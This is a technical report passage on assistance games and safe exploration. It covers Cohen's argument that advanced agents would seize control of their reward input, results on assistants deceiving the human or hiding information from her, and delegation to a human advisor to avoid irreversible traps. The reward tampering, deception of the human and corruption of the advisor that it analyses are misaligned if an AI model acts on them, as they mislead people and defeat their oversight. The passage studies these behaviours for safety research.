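A test can also teach H about the dynamics. If she watches R cross the grass safely, her next walk will reflect more accurate beliefs, and R can interpret it more easily. But a planner that can predict her reactions may also use them in ways she would not want. If H's objections lower the reward R expects, and R can prevent her from objecting, it matters a great deal whether R treats an objection as evidence or as an outcome to avoid.

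### What H's signal refers to

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an idealised agent that receives observations about its goal in an unknown environment can never use them to distinguish the message from what the message refers to. If people send a large reward to show that they are satisfied with something in the world, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and no observation can refute that.

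Michael Cohen explained the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards as either the number on the box or the number the camera reads. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both hypotheses predict every observation equally well, so by Bayes' rule their relative odds stay the same as in the prior.

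The agent can test whether its reward is the number on the box or the number the camera sees by holding up a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. It then receives the number on the paper as its reward, which rules out the number on the box. An agent that maximises the number the camera sees has a reason to take control of the camera and stop anyone from interfering, even if this makes the world much worse.

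Cohen said that the conclusion rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't start out with an overwhelming bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended.
4. Experiments that could separate the hypotheses cost it little.
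5. Its actions are varied enough that some plan for seizing control of the reward probably exists.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat weaker opponents, including people, in any contest it can win.

Cohen doesn't think these assumptions always hold. For a chess program, "I get reward for winning at chess" is so much simpler than a hypothesis about a computer on Earth that the program would never test the more complex one. An agent that maximizes only its next few rewards may lose more reward by experimenting than it gains. Cohen has also designed an agent to break the second assumption.

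A rough calculation shows how the third and fourth assumptions work together. Suppose the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 1%. If the hypothesis is true, controlling the camera would gain the agent 0.5 reward per step, and testing it reduces reward by 1 in total. Testing then raises expected reward if the agent has more than 200 steps left. With a prior of one in a million, it needs more than two million steps.

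#### Does the argument apply to CIRL?

Unlike the agent with the camera, R in a CIRL game receives no reward signal. Chance fixes θ before the first move, so R can't change what H wants by tampering with her messages. If R forged a note from H approving a table on the grass, it would learn nothing from the note, because R knows it wrote the note itself. This protection comes from the definition of the game, in which the designer makes Cohen's third assumption false by giving zero prior probability to the idea that H's approval is itself the goal.

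Keeping it false is harder if R has to learn everything from raw sensor data. Cohen has separately pointed out that methods for inverse reinforcement learning usually assume a simple world with a finite list of states, and often don't specify how a program would turn its observations into a record of what the human did. "H went round the grass" and "the camera showed a figure going round the grass" fit the data equally well until something interferes with the camera. The reward function raises the same problem because it scores world states. If R never sees those states directly, it needs a reason to prefer "the table is on the terrace" to "the camera shows a table on the terrace".

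Cohen and colleagues discuss inverse reinforcement learning as one of five approaches to avoiding the problem and have concerns about all five. The others are myopia, imitation learning, risk aversion and quantilization, which means choosing at random among fairly good actions instead of always taking the best one.

#### Objections and answers

One reply is that the idealised agent is the wrong thing to study. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which produced much of the work on CIRL, told Cohen that aligning an agent of that kind seemed doomed but that the systems people build would be nothing like it. The researcher also denied that anyone there thought inverse reinforcement learning was nearly complete.

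Cohen answered that an agent is competent only if its model of the world is close to the truth, and that a Bayesian agent with a broad enough set of hypotheses also converges to the truth, so any competent agent will end up with a similar model. Cohen concluded that if the Bayesian version of an idea is unsafe, a real system based on the same idea will either be incompetent or have the same fault, unless there is a particular reason it wouldn't. The researcher rejected the premise that an agent can be divided into goals, a world model and a planner, but agreed that the reasoning might plausibly hold if that division were right. The CIRL solvers described so far do have separate goals, dynamics and planning, so Cohen's argument applies to them more directly than to a network that learns its behaviour as a whole.

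They also discussed whether R needs to be certain about the reward. Cohen noted that when several reward functions fit the data equally well, as with H's endless detours, even unlimited data won't decide between them. The researcher asked why that mattered if R could be certain what to do. R doesn't need to know why H uses the path round the grass if it only has to keep that path clear, but it does need to know before it sets out her breakfast table.

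The interviewers for Hear This Idea also objected, drawing on Alex Turner's post "Reward is not the optimization target", that an agent needn't want reward. In training, reward selects which behaviours survive, much as a breeder selects dogs, and the dogs needn't know about the breeder or care about being selected. Cohen replied that for some tasks an agent has to find out during the task what counts as success. For example, an agent playing a series of unfamiliar video games has to treat something it sees, such as the score, as evidence of its goal, and it may be able to tamper with whatever it sees. He accepted that a program trained for one narrow task might do it well without such reasoning.

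The interviewers also asked whether people could show the agent that the piece of paper doesn't count, for instance by pressing a button whenever the reward was false. Cohen answered that a slightly modified camera hypothesis would still fit the evidence, in which reward is what the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button. He thought many such complications might eventually make the hypothesis too complex for the agent to consider, and he wanted people to study this.

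The argument about what data can establish is convincing. Whether a given agent would act on the wrong hypothesis depends mostly on its prior, which nobody wrote down if the agent learned from experience. Cohen also doubted that weaker agents would tamper with their reward, because people would notice and switch them off, but this is reassuring only if people notice in time.

### When an optimal assistant hides information from H

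R may have reasons to interfere with what H sees even if it wants exactly what she wants. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies games in which each player may see only part of the current state. Both players know the transition dynamics, so this problem differs from not knowing ω. R's action interferes with H's observations if another available action would have given her more information with the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward.

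"Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games" finds three reasons for an assistant to interfere with what H observes. One is that the assistant knows something H doesn't and has no better way of telling her. In the paper's example, H wants to install one of ten versions of a piece of software. She can see which versions are available, and the assistant can see which ones will work with her other programs. If the assistant can't send her a message, its best action is to remove the incompatible versions from her list. She can then choose well even if she takes the shortened list at face value.

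If the assistant has no private information, this reason no longer applies, and some optimal pair of policies involves no interference. The same is true if the assistant can send H unlimited messages without penalty, though the researchers doubt that real people and assistants will always understand each other.

A second reason for the assistant to distort what H sees is to find out what she wants. Suppose H cares a lot about whether a computer has a fast graphics processor and only a little about the brand of its main processor. If neither of the two computers available today has a fast graphics processor, her choice between them reveals only her brand preference. If the assistant makes one of them appear to have a fast graphics processor, her choice reveals the preference that matters for its later decisions, so deceiving her now helps it serve her better later. Free communication in both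 directions removes the need for this deception, because H can say what she prefers. But an assistant that shapes what H sees can also shape her answers, which matters if R is going to rely on her advice.

The third reason is that H makes mistakes. In one example, she chooses between an option worth 0 and a better one worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual shows which option is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better. Suppose she chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its expected value. With the manual she earns 3.86 on average, because she often chooses wrongly when the better option is worth only 1. With the summary, the better option always has an expected value of 4, and she earns 3.93 on average. The assistant therefore does slightly better by giving her the summary instead of the manual. The gain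 depends entirely on this model of her mistakes, which the researchers didn't test with people.

In a simulation of how these reasons trade off, H picks one of five products. Each product's value is the sum of two numbers, one that H sees and one that the assistant may see. The assistant can hide products from H. When the assistant had no private information, each extra product it hid lowered the average reward. As its private information increased, so did the best number of products to hide. When H chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four of the five products, which amounts to choosing for her.

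Some of these results also apply to unknown dynamics if ω is treated as a hidden part of the state. When neither player knows ω and both see everything that happens, R has no private information, so at least one optimal pair of policies involves no interference. If R knows ω and H doesn't, R may have a reason to interfere. R can remove that reason by announcing ω, as long as H understands the announcement. These two conclusions follow from the theorems, but Emmons and colleagues don't discuss this case. The theorems don't cover an H who is certain of something false about the dynamics.

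The paper also defines interference for whole policies. Under this definition, oddly, an assistant can interfere by not running a test. In one example, an assistant knows that a door is locked. If it tries the handle in front of H, she learns that the door is locked, so not trying the handle counts as interference when trying it has no downside. By the same reasoning, if R knows that the grass is firm and has two equally good routes to the shed, it should take the one across the grass while H is watching.

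## Handing the choice to the human when a test could do lasting harm

So far, R's mistakes have had limited consequences, such as a wasted step or a rut in the grass. Now suppose R looks after H's bonsai tree. R earns 0.5 a day by watering it from a can. R could also use an unlabelled bottle from the shed. If the bottle holds plant food, using it earns 1 a day. If it holds weedkiller, using it once kills the tree, and R earns nothing from then on. A dead tree is a trap, a state from which R can never recover the lost reward. The unknown ω is what the bottle holds, and R can test the contents only by pouring them on the tree.

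### Why trial and error fails

Theorists usually judge a learner by its regret, which is measured here against the best policy for the true dynamics. The learner succeeds if its regret grows more slowly than the horizon $t$, because its average loss per step then goes to zero.

No policy for the bottle achieves this in both worlds. Before it pours, R sees the same things whether the bottle holds food or weedkiller. If R first pours on day $d$, its regret after $t$ days is $0.5(d-1)$ in the food world, because it waited, and $0.5(t-d+1)$ in the weedkiller world. The two regrets add up to $t/2$ for every $d$, and also if R never pours or picks its day at random. Over 1,000 days, R's regret is therefore at least 250 in one of the two worlds.

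*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a starker example, in which R has no fallback like the watering can. One action earns 1 at every step, and the other leads to a state that earns 0 forever. In a second world the two actions are swapped, so R could lose all future reward by trying the wrong one first.

Most theorems about learning avoid the problem by assuming that the world has no traps, or that someone resets it after each episode. Kosoy points out that algorithms with such guarantees for general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

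Caution also causes some loss. For a pair of candidate systems, *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (2026) defines this loss as the least regret in the first system among policies that stay safe in both and hold back from committing with at least a given probability. For a robot that must never risk the tree, the loss is $t/2$ if the bottle holds food.

### What a Bayes-adaptive robot does with the bottle

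Let $p$ be R's prior probability that the bottle holds food. Pouring on the first day earns $pt$ on average and using the can earns $0.5t$, so a Bayes-adaptive robot pours if $p$ is above one half, regardless of the horizon.

Compare a bottle whose wrong contents would only spoil one day. Pouring is then worthwhile if

$$\frac{p}{1-p}>\frac1t ,$$

so over 1,000 days R should try the bottle even if the chance of food is only about 0.1%. A long future makes R bolder about mistakes it can recover from, but not about traps, where the future is what it stands to lose.

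With $p=0.6$, R pours at once, even though by its own estimate it has a 40% chance of killing the tree. With $p=0.4$, it never pours, so it never sees any evidence about the bottle, and the tree never gets fed even if the bottle contains food. Both robots act optimally under their priors, but that is little reassurance if the designer chose the prior without knowing anything about the bottle.

More exploration does not solve this. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites two earlier theorems about very general environments. Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a Bayes-optimal agent may never learn to act optimally if it believes exploring would lose too much reward. Cohen and colleagues showed in 2021 that agents which explore enough to become optimal must eventually try every sequence of actions, including those that destroy them.

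R has to get the missing knowledge from a source other than its own trials. In the bonsai example, H may know what is in the bottle.

### Delegation as an extra action

Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (DIRL), gives the agent R one extra action, delegation. When R delegates, an advisor chooses the action for that step. That action affects the world exactly as if R had chosen it, and R sees the choice and the result. At all other steps the advisor does nothing.

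In DIRL, R doesn't know the environment or the reward function and never sees a reward, while the advisor knows both. Kosoy therefore presents DIRL as a special case of CIRL. In this report's notation, the advisor is an H who knows θ and ω, but she doesn't plan jointly with R. Her policy only has to satisfy a condition on how rational she is, so DIRL is closer to planning against a model of H than to the coordinator's solution.

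Let $V(h)$ be the best value still achievable after history $h$, and $Q(h,a)$ the best value achievable after taking action $a$ there. The condition is

$$\pi^H(a\mid h)\;\le\;e^{-\beta\,[V(h)-Q(h,a)]}\;\max_{a^*}\pi^H(a^*\mid h).$$

The human must be less likely to take an action that loses value than to take her favourite action, by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss. The parameter β sets how strictly this holds. Values are averages over the whole discounted future and lie between 0 and 1. The parameter $t$ sets how far ahead the players look, so one wasted day loses about $1/t$, while a trap loses a fixed share of the total however large $t$ is.

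In the comments under the post, Kosoy illustrates the condition with three actions. The first leads to a trap, the second earns 0 and the third earns 1. We can picture three unlabelled bottles that contain weedkiller, nothing and plant food, with no watering can. With $t=1{,}000$ and $\beta=100$:

- H may pick the weedkiller at most $e^{-100}$ times as often as the food, which is less than once in $10^{43}$ choices.
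- She has to pick the food only $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.1, times as often as the empty bottle.

So the condition is extremely strict about traps but allows many wasted days. A person who reached for the weedkiller once in 10,000 tries would have a β of about 9.

R has to work out from H's choices which bottle she prefers and then use it without her, because if R always delegated, this H would use the empty bottle almost half the time and earn only about half the available reward. Learning her preference is slow because it is so weak. Each delegation shifts the log-odds between "food" and "empty" by only 0.005 on average, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about 600 delegations. If she picked the food nine times out of ten, two delegations would usually be enough.

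#### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem covers a countable list of hypotheses, each a pair of an environment and a reward function. The environments don't have to be Markov. Suppose the true pair is on the list and, under every hypothesis, the advisor would satisfy the condition with a β that grows faster than $t^{2/3}$. Then some policy gets as close as we like to the optimal reward once the horizon is long enough.

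Kosoy also proves that if any policy achieves this, so does a Bayes-optimal policy whose prior gives each hypothesis a positive probability. A Bayes-adaptive robot therefore needs an action that delegates to the advisor and a correct model of the advisor, but no special rule about traps.

The two-thirds power comes from balancing two kinds of loss. Suppose R acts alone whenever some action has an expected loss below $t^{-y}/\beta$, and delegates otherwise.

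1. R acts alone on up to about $t$ steps and loses at most $t^{-y}/\beta$ on each, for a total of $t^{1-y}/\beta$.
2. R delegates only when every action looks too risky under its current belief. The hypotheses must then disagree about what H would do, and her choice gives R information of at least the order of $t^{-2y}$.
3. With a finite list of $N$ hypotheses, R has at most $\ln N$ of uncertainty to remove, so it delegates at most on the order of $t^{2y}$ times.
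4. H isn't perfect either. Each delegation loses on the order of $1/\beta$, for a total of $t^{2y}/\beta$.

A smaller $y$ increases the loss from acting alone, and a larger $y$ increases the loss from delegating. The two losses balance when $1-y=2y$, so $y=1/3$ and both are of order $t^{2/3}/\beta$. They go to zero only if $\beta$ grows faster than $t^{2/3}$. In the proof, R also discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below $t^{-1/3}$, and the risk of discarding the true one shrinks as $t$ grows.

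These bounds are informative only over very long horizons. For three actions and six hypotheses (the six ways to arrange the bottles), the constants in the proof give a bound of about $323\,t^{2/3}$ delegations. This is less than $t$ only when $t$ is above 34 million, or more than 90,000 years of daily watering. R would probably need far fewer delegations in practice, but the theorem doesn't show this.

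One commenter objected that an advisor who picks every action with some positive probability will sometimes fall into the trap, so regret should grow in proportion to the horizon. Kosoy agreed that the probability is positive but replied that both policies depend on $t$. A designer who plans for a longer future needs a more careful advisor, and the probability of falling into the trap goes to zero as the horizon grows. A real person doesn't become more careful because the designer chose a larger $t$, so for a given H the result is best read as a limit on how far ahead R can safely rely on her.

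### An advisor who only has beliefs

H may not know what is in the bottle. Kosoy concedes that it is unrealistic to assume an advisor who in effect knows the true environment, but argues that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because nobody can guarantee a good result when the same act is fatal in one possible environment and necessary in another. A designer can reasonably want only a robot that does as well as the designer's own knowledge allows.

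A corollary covers the case where the advisor has a probability distribution over environments and acts rationally with respect to it. R's prior must treat her beliefs as calibrated, so given that she believes food has a probability of 90%, R must also assign it 90%. As the horizon grows, R's expected reward then approaches the best that any policy could achieve under her beliefs.

So if H is 90% sure that the bottle holds food, R will learn to pour it, and one time in ten the tree dies. That is the right gamble given what she knows. If she is overconfident and the bottle holds food only 60% of the time, R takes the same gamble, and the corollary no longer describes what will happen. R then has to model her mistakes, as it did when H was wrong about the grass.

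Calibration doesn't remove every danger of this kind. But a second corollary shows that if some policy could learn to act well in every environment the human considers possible, R comes close to the optimum in whichever of them is true.

### Advisors who become corrupted

R might also lose H as a source of information. It could sabotage the channel that carries her advice or manipulate her, or somebody else could take her place. Kosoy calls these events corruption and makes no assumptions about what the advisor does after one.

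The theorem still holds under two conditions. First, corruption must be avoidable: some policy can almost certainly avoid it for much longer than the planning horizon and still earn nearly the optimal reward. Second, until corruption happens, the advisor must act as if it would turn R into an agent that minimises her reward from then on. She therefore avoids corruption whenever R hands her the choice, so R can learn which actions lead to it without trying them.

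For example, suppose R could reroute H's messages through a program that always approves. Under the definition, H must treat this as at least as bad as letting the tree die. She must also recognise in advance which of her own actions would lead to it, but people often fail to notice manipulation even after it has happened.

Kosoy describes the assumption about the advisor as "unrealistically strong" and this part of it as "much too strong" in general. By the time a corruption occurs, R may have learned enough to detect it and carry on alone. Even if it hasn't, it can usually do better than the worst possible policy by relying on its prior.

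### When R can see the reward

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) replaces the rationality condition with a weaker one, and the 2019 paper gives the full result. An advisor is ε-sane if she never takes an action that destroys long-run value and takes a long-run optimal action with probability above ε. If H uses the food one day in ten and the empty bottle on the other nine, she is ε-sane for any ε below 0.1. In DIRL she would mislead R, because her choices are R's only evidence about reward.

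She can be this unhelpful because R now observes the reward. The 2019 theorem also assumes that the reward function is the same under every hypothesis, so only the dynamics and the advisor's policy are unknown. The numbers of states, actions and hypotheses must be finite.

The algorithm is a form of posterior sampling with a safety check:

1. Start with equal probabilities for all the hypotheses. At the start of each interval, draw one and follow its optimal policy.
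2. Before each action, check every hypothesis that is still in play. If any of them gives the advisor zero probability of taking this action here, delegate instead.
3. Update on what happens, including the advisor's choice, and discard hypotheses whose probability falls below a cut-off.
4. If R has discarded the hypothesis it was following, take any action that passes the check until the interval ends, and delegate if there is none.

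With the three bottles, R begins by delegating, since any bottle might be the weedkiller. Suppose H uses the middle one. A sane advisor never uses weedkiller, so R can now use the middle bottle itself. If R earns 1, it has found the food and no longer needs to delegate. If R earns 0, it knows the bottle is empty and delegates until H picks one of the other two.

For a discount factor γ, let $t=1/(1-\gamma)$. Kosoy proves that regret grows at most like $t^{3/4}$ and the number of delegations roughly like $t^{1/4}$. Ignoring constants, $t=10{,}000$ gives a regret bound of 1,000 and about 10 delegations, compared with 464 if delegations grew like $t^{2/3}$. Sane advisors reveal more per delegation than the barely decided advisor DIRL allows, because one use of a bottle proves that it isn't deadly. The constants matter, though, because the bound grows roughly like $N^{3/2}$ in the number of hypotheses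 $N$, so doubling $N$ nearly triples it. The designer also has to fix the horizon in advance.

In a comment on the 2017 post, Michael Cohen objected that the proof assumes every state is reachable from the start, so the result might apply only to worlds without traps. This doesn't seem right, because a living tree can become a dead one, and the proof doesn't require that the change be reversible.

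The more serious limit is what the model requires of H. Kosoy writes that this requirement is "still unrealistic for humans in the real world", and that it makes the model unsuitable for an AI meant to prevent catastrophes, since the advisor can already avoid all of them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Kosoy was a research associate, mentions a later variant in its announcement *New paper* (2019). In that variant, the agent can prevent some catastrophes that the advisor could not prevent alone. The announcement also lists results on corruption that the 2019 paper left out for lack of space.

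### When no two situations are the same

If there are finitely many states, R can eventually consult H about each one, but a real tree never looks exactly the same twice. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025; journal version 2026) proves a result for infinitely many states, with traps and no resets. R never observes the reward, but at each step it can ask a mentor what she would do in the current state, and it learns her answer before it acts.

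The mentor doesn't have to be optimal, because the theorem measures regret against her policy instead of the best policy. If H always uses the watering can, a robot that does the same has no regret, even if the bottle is full of plant food.

Their central assumption is local generalisation. Let $\pi^H(s)$ be what H does in state $s$. If R uses in $s$ the action she would choose in another state $s'$, the distribution over next states must stay close to the one her own action would give:

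$$\big\lVert T(\cdot\mid s,\pi^H(s))-T(\cdot\mid s,\pi^H(s'))\big\rVert_{TV}\;\le\;L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert .$$

The left-hand side is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If a dose of food is right for a tree 30 cm tall, it is probably about right for one 31 cm tall. The constant $L$ sets how quickly the advice becomes unreliable, and R doesn't need to know it.

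R runs an ordinary learning algorithm that predicts what H would do. Before taking the predicted action, R looks at the past states where it asked for help because the situation was unfamiliar and H responded with that same action. If the most similar of these states is still too different from the current one, R asks for help again. Otherwise it takes the action, though it still asks at random now and then to keep its predictions accurate.

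The proof first shows that the total extra risk of disaster compared with H, summed over all $t$ steps, goes to zero as $t$ grows. One disaster can ruin at most all $t$ steps of reward, so total regret is at most about $t$ times that risk. If it takes $k$ numbers to describe a state, both the regret and the number of questions are of order

$$t^{(2k+1)/(2k+2)},$$

apart from logarithms and constants. The theorem also requires that R know a class of policies that includes H's, and that this class be simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting without traps.

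If one number describes each state, R needs to ask about 32,000 questions in a million steps. With ten numbers per state, it needs about 530,000, more than one every two steps, and the rate falls to one step in ten only after $10^{22}$ steps. Plaut and colleagues say that the bounds are barely sublinear when $k$ is large and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. R must also measure the distance between states perfectly, which amounts to detecting unfamiliar situations perfectly. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial set of recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions.

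Kosoy's 2019 theorem bounds regret in terms of the number of hypotheses. The number of states doesn't appear in it, although they describe the bound as growing linearly with that number.

### A 2026 agent that expects the worst from novelty

Ebtekar and Cohen give R mentors and also change its prior. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the prior allows for rewards as low as $-L$, where $L$ is now a large number that the designer picks. So after a long run of good rewards, R sees little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new.

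In the bonsai example, suppose R thinks that pouring a bad bottle would earn $-L$ from then on. R pours only if $p-(1-p)L>0.5$, where $p$ is the probability that the bottle is food. With $L=100$, $p$ has to be above 99.5% instead of 50%.

The agent observes the reward and hands control to a mentor whenever the value it predicts falls to $-1$ or below. It also lets a randomly chosen mentor take over for a while, with a probability that shrinks like $t^{-1/3}$, so it discovers good strategies it would have been too cautious to try. It does nearly as well as its best mentor, or better, on all but about $t^{2/3}$ of the first $t$ steps.

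The safety theorem concerns events that a short computer program can recognise. If $L$ is large enough for the length of that program, the agent's own optimising policy never triggers the event before a mentor has. The required $L$ doubles with each extra bit in the program. This protects the tree if a short enough program can recognise "R used the unlabelled bottle" and no mentor ever uses that bottle.

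The agent treats good and bad novelty alike, so it will also refuse a harmless act that no mentor has taken. The agent also isn't computable as defined. The mentors must be able to stay safe in situations they take over from the agent. For example, an H who would never have overfed the tree may not know how to save one that R has already overfed.

Kosoy, Plaut and colleagues, and Ebtekar and Cohen prove theorems but report no experiments. Ebtekar and Cohen say experiments will be needed to see whether the balance between performance and safety suits real tasks. The nearest practical evidence is the test of ReQueST in which people did the exploring themselves to keep it safe, but R never had to decide when to ask for help in that test.

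### Choosing between delegation and planning on the full belief

| Approach | Does R see the reward? | What H must do | What R achieves | Help needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-adaptive planning, no delegation | No, in CIRL | Behave as R's model predicts | The best average reward under R's prior | None |
| DIRL | No | Avoid traps almost perfectly and slightly prefer better actions | Nearly optimal reward over long horizons | Order $t^{2/3}$ |
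| Kosoy (2019) | Yes | Never enter a trap, and sometimes act optimally | Regret of order $t^{3/4}$ | Order $t^{1/4}$ |
| Plaut and colleagues | No | Follow one policy from a known class | Nearly H's own reward | Order $t^{(2k+1)/(2k+2)}$ |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | Yes | Avoid catastrophes, even after R has acted | Nearly the best mentor's reward or more | About $t^{2/3}$ |

Of the approaches with delegation, only DIRL has R learn both the dynamics and the reward function from H, which is the problem R faces in CIRL. The 2019 theorem takes the reward function as given, and Plaut and colleagues don't need the reward function because R only has to match H. Copying H also avoids the difficulty in the garden example, because R can leave the bottle alone whenever she does, without knowing whether she avoids it because it holds weedkiller or because she wants her bonsai to stay small.

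Delegation is compatible with Bayesian planning if the planner can choose it as an action. In the example with the single bottle and the watering can, suppose the bottle has a 99% probability of holding food, 1,000 days remain, and H knows what it holds. Asking her first saves the tree in one case in a hundred, and the tree is then worth 500, so asking is worth $0.01\times500=5$. An exact planner asks unless interrupting her lowers the reward by more than 5.

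The weak point is again the prior. If the designer enters 99.9% without good evidence, asking seems to be worth only 0.5, and R may pour without asking. The 2019 algorithm starts every hypothesis at the same probability, so an overconfident designer can't cause this mistake as long as weedkiller is on the list. If it isn't, both methods fail. Plaut and colleagues' similarity test doesn't need a list of possible dynamics, but it requires asking many more questions.

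For a household robot, it makes sense to plan on the full belief for actions R can undo and to apply a stricter rule to the rest. If any dynamics the designer takes seriously would make one of those other actions a trap, R should let H choose unless it has seen her take that action in a very similar situation. This works only if H knows more than R about the danger. If she has never seen the bottle either, she could kill the tree too, so R should use the watering can until somebody finds out what the bottle holds.
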